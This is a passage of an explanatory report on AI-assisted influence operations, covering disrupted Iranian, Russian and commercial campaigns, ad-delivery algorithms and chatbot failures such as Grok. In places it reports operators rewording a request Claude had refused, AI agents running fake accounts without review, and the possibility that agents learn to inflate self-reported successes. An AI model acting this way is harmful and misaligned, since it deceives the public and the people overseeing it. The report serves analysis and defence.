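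Bogus Bylines may not have been a state campaign. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that OpenAI could not establish a link to the Iranian government and thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client.

### Does autonomy or the outlet explain reach?

The companies rated most of these operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. The officials' account does not include a rating for the agent campaigns, but those campaigns would belong in at least Category Two because the agents posted on several platforms.

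| Campaign | What people decided | What AI did | How it reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian agents | Target, political line, removal of safeguards | Opened accounts, wrote and posted | Fake accounts | None given |
| Central African Republic | Topics and talking points | Scripts, posts, staff scores | FM radio, local news | Four |
| Russian state-media desks | Stories and editing | Articles, captions, voiceovers | State broadcasters and Telegram | None given |
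| Three Iranian institutions | Doctrine and themes | Plans, personas, posts | Channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| UAE-linked campaign | Mission and targets | Reports, profiles, testimony | Fake influencers, a front organisation | Three |
| Dark Clark | Most of the operation | Internal reports, some fakes | Schools, a think tank, news outlets | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Drafts and choice of outlets | Editing and pitches | Small news and opinion sites | Four |
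| Bogus Bylines, comments | Subjects | Comments | Social media | Two |

The operations rated highest in the table used news outlets and depended heavily on human decisions, which seems to answer the question. Anthropic also says that genuine reach in its cases was widest where state media distributed the material, and that most of the other content drew little or no response.

The two strands of Bogus Bylines, articles and comments, make the fairest comparison because the same operators used the same model to write about the same war. The articles reached Category Four, while the comments, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*, stayed in Category Two. CNA reports that the comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts.

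But this result partly follows from how the scale works. It rates an operation highly if news media carry its message, so a campaign that places articles scores well even if few people read them. The publications were mostly small, and CNN judged that none appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation. 24 Chasa adds that the published articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media. A rating of four for the articles and two for the comments therefore shows that editors accepted the articles, but not how many more people read them than read the comments.

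View counts would be a better test, although the available ones come from different campaigns. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, from the security company Recorded Future, cites two. In the first, Iranian diplomats' accounts drew nearly one billion views and 22 million likes in 50 days, 30 times their prewar baseline, while posting AI-made memes that mocked American leaders. Because the accounts were openly official and had a war to discuss, it is hard to say how much of the increase the memes themselves caused.

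By contrast, the analysis firm Cyabra found that 47 fake accounts drew more than 40 million views with AI-made videos of US military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. The accounts averaged about 850,000 views each without the backing of an established outlet. Cyabra also suspects that hundreds of the videos came from only two or three prompts, which a person could have approved in a minute without seeing any of the videos.

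Weak results from other operations suggest that an operation needs more than the appearance of an institution to succeed. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies of real academics' work and that individual posts had few views. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. By contrast, Dark Clark's Social Research Center had real employees who did original research, and the same operators tricked real schools into holding events that a news outlet could report.

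Elsewhere in Anthropic's report, more automation did not clearly bring more reach. A person working alone in rural Bangladesh, with no sign of state direction, wrote one program that used Claude to invent news in fixed batches and another that queued the videos on YouTube up to months ahead. Anthropic called the operation semi-autonomous and rated it Category Three, the same as the Iranian institutions with their dozens of activists. On that evidence, automation reduced the labor needed, letting one person do the work of an office.

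Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale before joining OpenAI as an investigator, told reporters in 2024 that AI did not solve the main problem, distribution, and that operators would struggle without a credible way to put content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). The cases since then mostly support him. They don't show what would happen if AI agents became good at winning followers, because the campaign that came closest to trying this has the least public evidence.

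However, operators have less control over what they publish in other people's outlets. The Central African coordinator's network had its own radio station and could have broadcast a correction the next morning. The Iranian writers could not delete an article from the Middle East Monitor and would have had to ask an editor to remove it, probably still under a false identity. The fake author's posts on Daily Kos were still up when KJZZ's report appeared. Among these operations, only those with access to state media had both an existing audience and a practical way to retract a story.

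### What changed when one propaganda site adopted AI

Campaigns differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of AI, so a study of one campaign before and after it adopted AI is valuable. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other publications with light editing. It then began using GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to rewrite them with a political slant, and some of the published articles still contained traces of the instructions given to the model.

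After the change, the site published more than twice as many articles a day and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed articles from both periods to 880 Americans, who found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

The study established that AI helped a real propaganda outlet produce more articles, which simulated campaigns could not show. The site's influence did not necessarily double, because twice as many equally persuasive articles have twice the effect only if they reach twice as many readers. The survey did not measure readership, since researchers gave respondents the articles. The study also covers a single site, where staff or orders may have changed at the same time as the software.

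The result is less favourable for human review. An editor who spent ten minutes on each article before the change would have had less than five afterwards, unless the site hired more people. The leftover instructions suggest that nobody read the articles closely, since anyone who checked the text even once should have noticed them.

### What the operators told their superiors

For its October report, OpenAI could compare what Dark Clark's operators told their superiors with what had happened, because the operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT. Some of these internal reports were accurate enough to lead investigators to real events, such as the one at the Peruvian school. Others exaggerated the results or took credit for things the operators had not done. CNA reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents in the target countries that they could claim, "even if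 they had not been involved".

Similarly, the Iranian operators used what OpenAI called a deceptive calculation in their reports to measure the impact of their social media comments, possibly to make themselves look more effective.

Exaggeration is an old problem in organisations that pay for results nobody can easily check. A false claim of credit is harder to detect than an inflated number because the event is real. Lautman's two examples, both from Argentina, are a fabricated story that President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. A superior in Moscow checking the report could find the story and a photograph of the wall, but neither would show who was responsible.

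Suppose a commander has two teams. Team A causes eight events in three months and reports eight. Team B causes five, finds fifteen more in the local press and reports all twenty. The commander confirms that every event took place. Team B now appears two and a half times as productive as Team A and gets the larger budget, although it achieved less. In its next report, Team A will probably also claim events it did not cause.

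This is Goodhart's law inside the operator's organisation. Just as the health department's algorithm favoured clicks, a commander here favours the team with the most impressive reports, which a language model makes easy to write.

Invented successes waste money, and they also make it harder for a commander to notice an effect in time to act on it, including an effect nobody wanted. Staff who are inventing successes have little reason to mention a forged recording that made people angry with Russia instead of Ukraine, or a story that got no response. The commander would read mostly about effects that never happened and little about those that needed correcting, so a commander who could halt the operation would find no reason in the reports to do so.

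One of OpenAI's examples, the story about the dog collars, may be less clear than it looks, because journalists and researchers had previously attributed it to Politology, which Anthropic linked to the Central African radio campaign. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, but OpenAI could not determine whether Dark Clark and Politology were the same organisation. If they were, the operators might have been taking some credit that belonged to colleagues rather than inventing a success. Their requests for incidents to claim are much stronger evidence of invention.

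Internal reports are sometimes accurate. In 2025 OpenAI caught a Chinese operation, which it named Sneer Review, whose staff had used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they set up and ran the campaign. According to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the network's behaviour online closely matched the review. The review covered what armed forces call performance, meaning the steps staff had taken, which any superior could check against the network's accounts. The false reports from 2026 concerned effectiveness, where staff have more to gain from lying and are less likely to be caught.

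A commander could make it harder for teams to falsely claim credit by asking each one to state in advance what it intended to cause, where and by when. A team that had promised an event at a school in Lima could not later claim graffiti in Buenos Aires instead. A second group with no stake in the outcome could then look for the event and ask people there how it came about. Covert operators may resist both ideas, since each creates more documents and lets more people know the secret.

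Giving the work to agents might reduce this kind of fraud, because an agent's log records each post and reply, and it would be hard to add false entries afterwards. But the log would cover only output and reactions such as clicks and comments, so the commander would have an accurate record of the output and still have to guess at its effect. Agents might also learn to exaggerate if the system rewarded them for successes they reported themselves.

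### What AI companies can and cannot see

Almost everything known about the campaigns that people directed comes from the companies whose models those people used. Anthropic can often see an operation while its users are still planning it and choosing targets, and can then ban their accounts before the campaign has an audience. A social network usually sees only the finished posts. OpenAI could read about salaries, hiring and dismissals at the Social Research Center, which led it to conclude that the Russians controlled the organisation and were not merely watching it. Few outside investigators get such evidence. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who worked on the DCWeekly study, told KJZZ that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

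Once material leaves its service, Anthropic can trace it only by searching the internet, exchanging data with other companies and relying on public reporting. It matched Claude's text with published Russian state-media content ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast, but could not say what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. In the UAE case, Anthropic refers in its summary to testimony delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but says in its detailed account that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

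An operator can also divide its work among AI companies. Lautman reports that All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Each company would see only the part of the campaign that used its own model, unless the two shared information. They sometimes do. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a domestic campaign in Kenya.

The companies also rate the operations they have stopped. They may want the operations they catch to look important, or the harm done with their products to look small, and it isn't obvious which motive is stronger. Others can check a rating when the companies publish the accounts, posts and article titles behind it. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this to some extent, though OpenAI did not disclose how many ChatGPT accounts it had banned in October.

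These limits distort the comparison between autonomous and human-run campaigns. People who type instructions into ChatGPT or Claude leave records that investigators can read, so their campaigns make up most of the companies' reports. The Iranian and Chinese agents ran on downloaded models, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have seen the prompts. There may be more such campaigns, including successful ones, and their absence from the companies' reports is not evidence that they don't exist.

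Operators appear to be moving in that direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, reports that threat actors are increasingly going beyond basic prompting to deploy autonomous groups of agents. It covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini. Greater autonomy does not necessarily bring a larger audience. But a campaign run by agents on the operator's own computers would leave no drafts or staff reports on an AI company's servers, so investigators would have to work from its accounts and posts.

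## What have advertising, platforms and influence-for-hire firms shown?

Advertisers handed much of the influence cycle to software years before Iran or China ran campaigns with AI agents. A company that buys an ad on Facebook sets a goal and a budget, and the platform's software largely decides who sees it. Researchers can study this more easily than a covert campaign because they can buy ads themselves and check who receives them. Firms that sell covert influence leave much less evidence, and their clients usually stay unknown.

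### An auction for every view

When someone opens a page with space for an ad, software holds an auction for that space, often within about a tenth of a second. Advertisers set their bids and instructions in advance, so nobody approves the match between a particular ad and a particular person. On Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, the highest bid doesn't always win. Meta ranks the competing ads by

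total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Ad quality depends on signals such as how many people hide the ad.

Suppose a city health department bids $1 per click for an ad about free flu vaccination, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 2% of women would click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad's total value is 2 cents per viewer. A cosmetics company is competing for the same spaces with an ad worth 3 cents for a woman and 1 cent for a man. The department's ad therefore reaches only men, even though the department didn't target by sex. If it doubled its bid, its ad would reach both.

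Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this pattern in *Algorithmic Bias?*, a study of an ad for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. They targeted men and women equally, but more men saw the ad, even though women who saw it were more likely than men to click. They attribute this to competition among advertisers, which makes young women more expensive to reach.

### Letting the platform choose the audience and the wording

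Meta's Advantage+ tools automatically choose audiences, divide budgets and alter ads. In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the newsletter Stratechery that a business would eventually need only to state its objective and connect a bank account. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to automate ads fully by the end of 2026. A business would supply a product picture and a budget, and Meta's software would make the images, video and text and choose the audience.

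In October 2025 Meta said that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through its end-to-end AI tools. Many advertisers had therefore let these tools choose their audiences well before the target date. The figure doesn't show how many had also let a model write the ad.

Under the rules Meta had published by then, an advertiser could still set a few firm limits, including a location, a minimum age and a list of people to exclude. Other preferences, such as reaching women in their forties who like running, became suggestions that the software could go beyond. The advertiser could preview the ad, switch off particular automatic edits and pause the campaign. Meta reported results by age, sex, region and placement, but not why the system had chosen one person over another.

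The veto is useful only to an advertiser who checks the settings. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta's tools had replaced a menswear brand's best-performing ad, which showed a young man in a T-shirt, with an AI-generated picture of an elderly woman in an armchair. An employee who had approved the original ad would have had no reason to expect the replacement. Advertisers also complained that some of these features had turned back on automatically.

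### The same targeting, different audiences

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested how much advertisers determine who sees their ads. They bought Facebook ads as ordinary customers, gave each group of ads the same targeting, and changed one thing at a time.

They first changed only the daily budget. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were over 55% men, and the most expensive reached audiences that were over 55% women. This fits the auction example, in which a low bidder loses the viewers other advertisers want most.

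Next they kept the budget the same and changed the content. Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences that were more than 80% men, while ads about cosmetics reached audiences that were more than 90% women. To find out whether people's reactions had caused this skew, the researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that a person would see a blank white square but software could still read the image. The skew remained, so it must have come largely from Facebook's automated reading of the picture and not from what viewers clicked.

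Measuring viewers' race took more work, because Facebook reports where viewers live but not their race. The researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which include voters' self-reported race. They uploaded lists of Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then swapped the areas to cancel out local differences. The location report showed which group had seen each ad. Ads about hip-hop reached audiences more than 85% Black, and ads about country music reached audiences more than 80% white.

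The last tests used ads for real jobs and housing, and the researchers asked for the same audience each time. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black. The racial mix of the audience also varied among the housing ads.

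The experiments are strong evidence that an ad can reach a skewed audience even when the operator chose a neutral one. They can't show how much each part of Facebook's system contributed, since the researchers saw only the results. They also measured only who saw a job ad, not who applied or was hired. Facebook replied that it opposed discrimination, had already changed its targeting tools and was exploring further changes.

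The health department could approve one ad for all parents of young children, and the software could show it mostly to mothers because the picture contained a baby. In a later study of political ads, *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), several of the same researchers found that Facebook charged more to show a candidate's ads to people of the opposite political leaning. A campaign that wanted to win over opponents would have spent a disproportionate share of its money reaching supporters.

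### What audits and settlements changed

In March 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and agreed that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target people by age, sex or postcode. The settlement removed advertisers' most obvious means of discriminating, but it did not address delivery, Facebook's own selection of who sees an ad, which was skewed in Ali's experiments even though the advertisers had not discriminated.

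*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs with similar requirements to test whether delivery was skewed for reasons other than who is qualified. One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The same test on LinkedIn did not find this skew.

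The US Justice Department went further than the earlier lawsuits when it sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022. The settlement required Meta to change how it delivers those ads, and the company built the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system estimates their mix by sex and race, compares it with the mix of everyone eligible to see the ad, and adjusts bids to bring the two closer. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

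Meta's new system reduces skew in ad delivery, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by Imana and colleagues, found that it also raised the price of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Under the settlement, the target is based on how often ads appear rather than how many different people see them, and Meta could meet it by showing a housing ad to fewer people in every group.

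Correction on this scale was slow. The first experiments appeared in 2019, but Meta did not launch the fix until January 2023. Meta later extended it from housing ads to job and credit ads in the United States, but it does not cover ads about vaccines or elections. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found, in a non-binding ruling, that Meta's delivery of job ads there had discriminated by sex.

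### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Platforms also rank posts that nobody has paid to promote. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. The company said it wanted to improve users' wellbeing, and accepted that people would spend less time on the site. Its staff needed a number to represent meaningful interaction, so the change was a large test of a proxy measure.

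Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 showed how the platform scored posts. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. Under those weights, a post with 200 likes would score 200, while a post with 20 likes, ten angry-face reactions and ten long, furious comments would score 370.

Staff found that publishers and political parties had noticed the effect of the new ranking. According to a 2019 internal report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to go from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Some parties told Facebook they worried about the long-term effect on democracy. Facebook's data scientists wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on public content such as politics and news, and that misinformation and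 violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

Facebook's staff noticed the problem long before the company corrected it. They proposed giving less weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing, and Facebook did this for civic and health posts in spring 2020, more than two years after the change. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix if it would noticeably reduce interactions. *The Washington Post* reported that the company set the value of an angry reaction to zero that September, and that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

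Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that any ranking system can promote some harmful posts. Zuckerberg denied that the company promoted anger for profit, saying advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content.

The documents are good evidence that the ranking changed what parties published, because the parties told Facebook so, but they are weaker evidence about its effect on voters. *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that removed reshared posts from thousands of consenting users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw much less political news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short for attitudes to change, and the experiment couldn't test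 what would happen if parties changed their posts for everyone.

### Grok, Tay and the time it takes to stop a chatbot

Correction delay is easier to measure for a chatbot that replies in public, because anyone can see when its harmful posts begin. In March 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets. The company said it had tested Tay extensively but had missed this attack.

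Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network X. It caused at least three similar failures within nine months.

| Start | What Grok published | What xAI said or did | Time until a halt or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, in replies on unrelated subjects | Blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions | Less than a day |
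| July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | Removed the faulty instructions and suspended text replies | About 16 hours after the faulty update |
| December 2025 | Sexualised edits of photographs of real people | Limited the feature to paying users, then blocked such edits more widely | About two weeks to the first limit and three to the second |

After the May failure, xAI promised to have a team monitor Grok around the clock and to add a check on changes to its instructions. The July failure came less than two months later. According to xAI, an update had reactivated old instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. When a user wrote something extremist, Grok's reply echoed it. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the faulty instructions stayed active into the afternoon. xAI then said it would block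 hate speech before Grok posted it.

The abuse in the December case was easy to notice, because the results appeared under the original photographs and women complained publicly that strangers were using Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group classified its sample, but even a tenth as many images would have been far more than any review team could check.

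xAI could have switched off the feature within minutes, as it had suspended Grok's replies in July. Instead, its first step was to restrict it to paying users, and Reuters reporters could still obtain such images in February 2026. The longest delay came from the decision about what to stop.

### Firms that sell influence

Covert influence firms can buy much of what they need. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan and left mostly dormant. Meta thinks the makers were probably storing them for later sale, because an older account attracts less suspicion than a new one. Clients can also buy decision-making. Anthropic found that the influence service it disrupted in 2025 used Claude both to write text for clients' personas and to decide when those personas should comment on, like or share real users' posts.

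### IntelEye

Former employees of NSO Group, which makes phone spyware, founded the Tel Aviv company IntelEye in 2023. The company says it bought about 10,000 social media accounts in 2026 and gave control of them to AI agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-source model. About 1,000 of the accounts became active. They commented on posts about Israel's coming election and tried to start conversations, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him.

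People at IntelEye chose the model, bought the accounts and set the agents to work. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the model then chose the topics and texts without direct human involvement, according to the Israeli news site ynet. If that is accurate, IntelEye comes closer to a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement than any other company described here. But the company also has an interest in saying so, because an experiment in which the model chose the political content sounds less like a campaign for a client.

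Sellek denies that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. He told *The New York Times* that the work was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. In *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's report on the *Times* investigation, he adds that the agents' comments were meant to increase engagement and were not very successful. Posting on both sides of an argument is consistent with either an experiment or an attempt to inflame the argument. Even if the work was research, its subjects were real voters just before an election, and IntelEye, like the Zurich researchers on Reddit, had not told them they were being tested. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have informed the platforms.

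Meta told the newspaper that the accounts looked like part of a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms, and that its automated systems had removed most of them. If so, Meta's software was the most effective check on IntelEye's agents. The Indian Express dates the campaign to the summer, but ynet reports that US intelligence had noticed it early in the year.

Meta's August report describes a second network, a commercial operation in Israel that used AI to write comments automatically. Reporting by ynet suggests that this was IntelEye, but the Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* treats it as a different company. The Times of Israel's account seems more likely, because Meta lists eight target countries and Israel is not among them. Meta also thinks the operation worked for several clients.

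The operators of one network on Instagram called their method "Mother-Child". A main account posed as a local news source, religious group or activist, and clusters of automated accounts left relevant comments on its posts to make it look popular. People had evidently chosen the political message for each country, such as anti-immigrant posts in Britain and anti-government posts in Angola, while AI wrote the comments. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts, some of which had about 248,000 followers between them. The network's own accounts could have made up only a small fraction of those followers, but Meta does not say how many of the others were real people.

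Meta concluded that such systems work "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The Jerusalem Post left out "per unit of output" when it quoted this. Those words matter because a person who writes one instruction for 10,000 comments intervenes very little per comment, but may still decide everything important about them. Meta also says in the report that it has not yet seen attackers use autonomous agents extensively at scale.

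### LKM Company

Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

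Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The instructions specified a fixed format, an exact length and three or four links to other articles on the same site, so that software could publish the result directly and search engines would rank the site higher. The system sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes. An editor couldn't have read them all in that time, though someone might have approved the original.

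Shivam (2026), in *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams*, points out that someone still had to decide the aim and the political line. Anthropic thinks the line changed with the client, because the network supported different political sides in different places. But Anthropic saw the instructions but not the contracts, so it doesn't know who ordered any of the articles.

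The 318 articles about the DRC mostly supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic says the work may have reflected the interests of customers with a stake in that conflict, but that it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing them. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) leaves out this uncertainty and describes LKM as an agency serving clients with strong interests in the conflict, as if Anthropic had established this.

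Anthropic rated the network Category Two because its content did not spread beyond its own sites and accounts. The operators had plenty of output to show a client, with an average of about 127 articles per site. Early popularity figures could also have misled them. The DRC page was the most shared in the network at first, but many of the accounts that followed the network in those weeks were fake. Software that treated those shares as demand would have written more about the DRC for accounts with no real readers.

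The evidence of failure is incomplete, however, because Anthropic counted engagement it could observe, such as likes and shares. That count would not include a reader who simply found an article through a search engine. Local journalists might not have noticed either. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, told Global Voices that his team had not recognised the full extent of the operation before Anthropic's report. He and his colleagues work with unreliable electricity and expensive internet connections, and many of the tools that could help them cost money.

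### BBS Bilisim

Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating elections to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Anthropic says the company sold access to the platform. The platform's documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but it was presented to outsiders as a defence against disinformation. The platform mainly targeted Malaysia.

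The operators used Claude to build profiles of all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies from census data and millions of voter records, with attention to race, religion and royalty, which are among the country's most sensitive subjects. Claude also helped them build the software that ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The accounts behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. A fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, published rewritten articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source.

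Software managed the accounts and rewrote the news, but people chose the country, the targets and the divisions to exploit. They also ordered dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude refused to write one dossier because it was political defamation, the operators reworded the request and continued.

The platform's dashboard let a user set how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Views normally indicate an audience's interest, but here a client could order them without any audience. A politician's staff, if unaware of the order, might mistake the views for real support. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard's numbers, some of which ran into the millions, and rated the operation Category Two.

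Who paid for the operation is unknown. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not link the operation to Anwar, his office or a particular election. The operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, apparently without success. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* reports that the regulator and the Turkish company denied involvement.

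The denial attributed to the company Anthropic accused may have come from a different company. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* (2026), a Turkish report, carries a statement from Bilgi Birikim Sistemleri, which also uses the initials BBS. The firm says it has no connection to the web addresses in Anthropic's report apart from a similar name. If this is the denial other outlets repeated, the accused company may not have responded at all.

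The Malaysian authorities depend on Anthropic for the evidence. CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* (2026) reports that the communications ministry told parliament on 17 November 2026 that the regulator was seeking more information from the company before deciding what to do. Malaysiakini's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* reports that about a week later the deputy minister said the inquiry had made no progress because Anthropic had not replied. Anthropic had banned the operation's Claude account by September, but more than two months later Malaysian voters still did not know who had tried to influence them.

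## Must operators give up review to keep pace with rivals?

An operator who checks every message publishes more slowly than one who checks none, and some defence writers conclude that the careful operator will lose. They argue that rivals already publish without approval, that the faster side gains an advantage, and that human approval is the slowest step in the cycle. The second premise matters most, because a rival's speed is a reason to hurry only if it gives the rival an advantage.

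### The argument for speed

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, gives one of the fuller versions of this argument. It starts from Boyd's cycle and argues that AI can cut the time needed for observation and orientation to almost nothing, but that the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. On this view, a rival that let the machine decide too would be faster by orders of magnitude.

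The essay's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A repair held overnight for human review may therefore arrive after the first attack.

The essay limits its claim to "a specific class of decisions", those where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive. Under its approach, people would still make most defence decisions, including in planning and intelligence analysis. Its examples are computer networks and weapons, and nobody has measured how much an influence campaign loses from a day's delay.

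The essay is more persuasive about review that exists only in name. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, while American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering. A reviewer in that position slows the work without making it safer. The essay recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until people can review it properly, or admitting that it is autonomous and designing controls for an autonomous system. An operator whose reviewers each approve 900 messages a day has the same choice.

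People who sell influence software apply the argument directly to messages. *AI and Influence* is an article on the news site Defense One sponsored by the defence contractor Leidos. Andrew Hallman, a former CIA officer now at Leidos, says in it that "speed and scale are key" and that the company's Imperium platform can adjust campaigns "in flight" instead of after weeks of planning and measurement. The article reports no trial. Stangle, who proposed approval within eight hours, also works for a contractor, so the two most specific arguments for faster influence work both come from people with something to sell.

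Patrick Roberson, a retired Army general who fought Islamic State, supports Imperium in the same article, but his account of that war points to an obstacle that faster publishing would not have removed. He says most people under the group's rule were just trying to survive, which limited how receptive they could be to messages against it.

Approval is the slowest step before publication, but measuring a small change in opinion afterward takes much longer than an eight-hour approval. Software that adjusts a campaign while it is running avoids that wait mainly by relying on proxy measures.

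### Keeping people at several points

Yayboke takes a middle position in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He wants the United States to use AI agents in offensive information operations abroad, and thinks a message's audience and timing matter as much as its content. In his design, agents find the websites and accounts that people in the target country follow, and human users check the list. Other agents collect and analyse what those sources publish, summarise it for commanders, and suggest when and where to release a message.

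Yayboke sets some conditions: the United States should not use these tools on its own population, AI-made content should never encourage or excuse harm to civilians, and people must have "multiple points of control in the loop". He is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the subject.

His proposal shows that some control need not slow a release, since staff can check a list of sources days before anyone needs it. But he doesn't say how many points of control there should be, or whether a person should read the message at one of them. He also suggests simulating thousands of possible outcomes to avoid harm, though simulated audiences may miss rare reactions.

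### Do rivals publish without approval?

Some operators have apparently given up review, including those behind the Iranian and Chinese agents of 2026, though Meta had not yet seen attackers use such agents extensively. According to Mako, the European Union's diplomatic service found AI tools in one in four of the foreign disinformation operations it detected in 2025. Mako expects that share to rise sharply and describes agentic systems as still at an early stage. The one-in-four figure doesn't show how many operators had stopped approving messages, since an operator who used AI only for translation would presumably count too.

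Not all rivals seem to be using AI to publish as much as possible. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a vendor's study of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that the accounts were becoming more like human users instead of flooding the site. The company thinks their operators are trying to stand out from low-quality AI content and evade the platforms' bot detection.

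Iran's wartime propaganda is the strongest recent case for speed. Recorded Future judges that AI almost certainly made Iranian operations faster, larger and more effective, but attributes Iran's strength to its older methods of cheap and deniable pressure. In RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, the analyst Max Lesser says Iran is doing better with foreign audiences because it has learned what resonates with Americans, such as cartoons in the style of Lego films. Iran had used AI for this before without much success. The Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Iran groups have used AI to troll Trump* (2026) reports that such memes drew millions of views but that their influence was unclear.

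### What experiments show about AI persuasion

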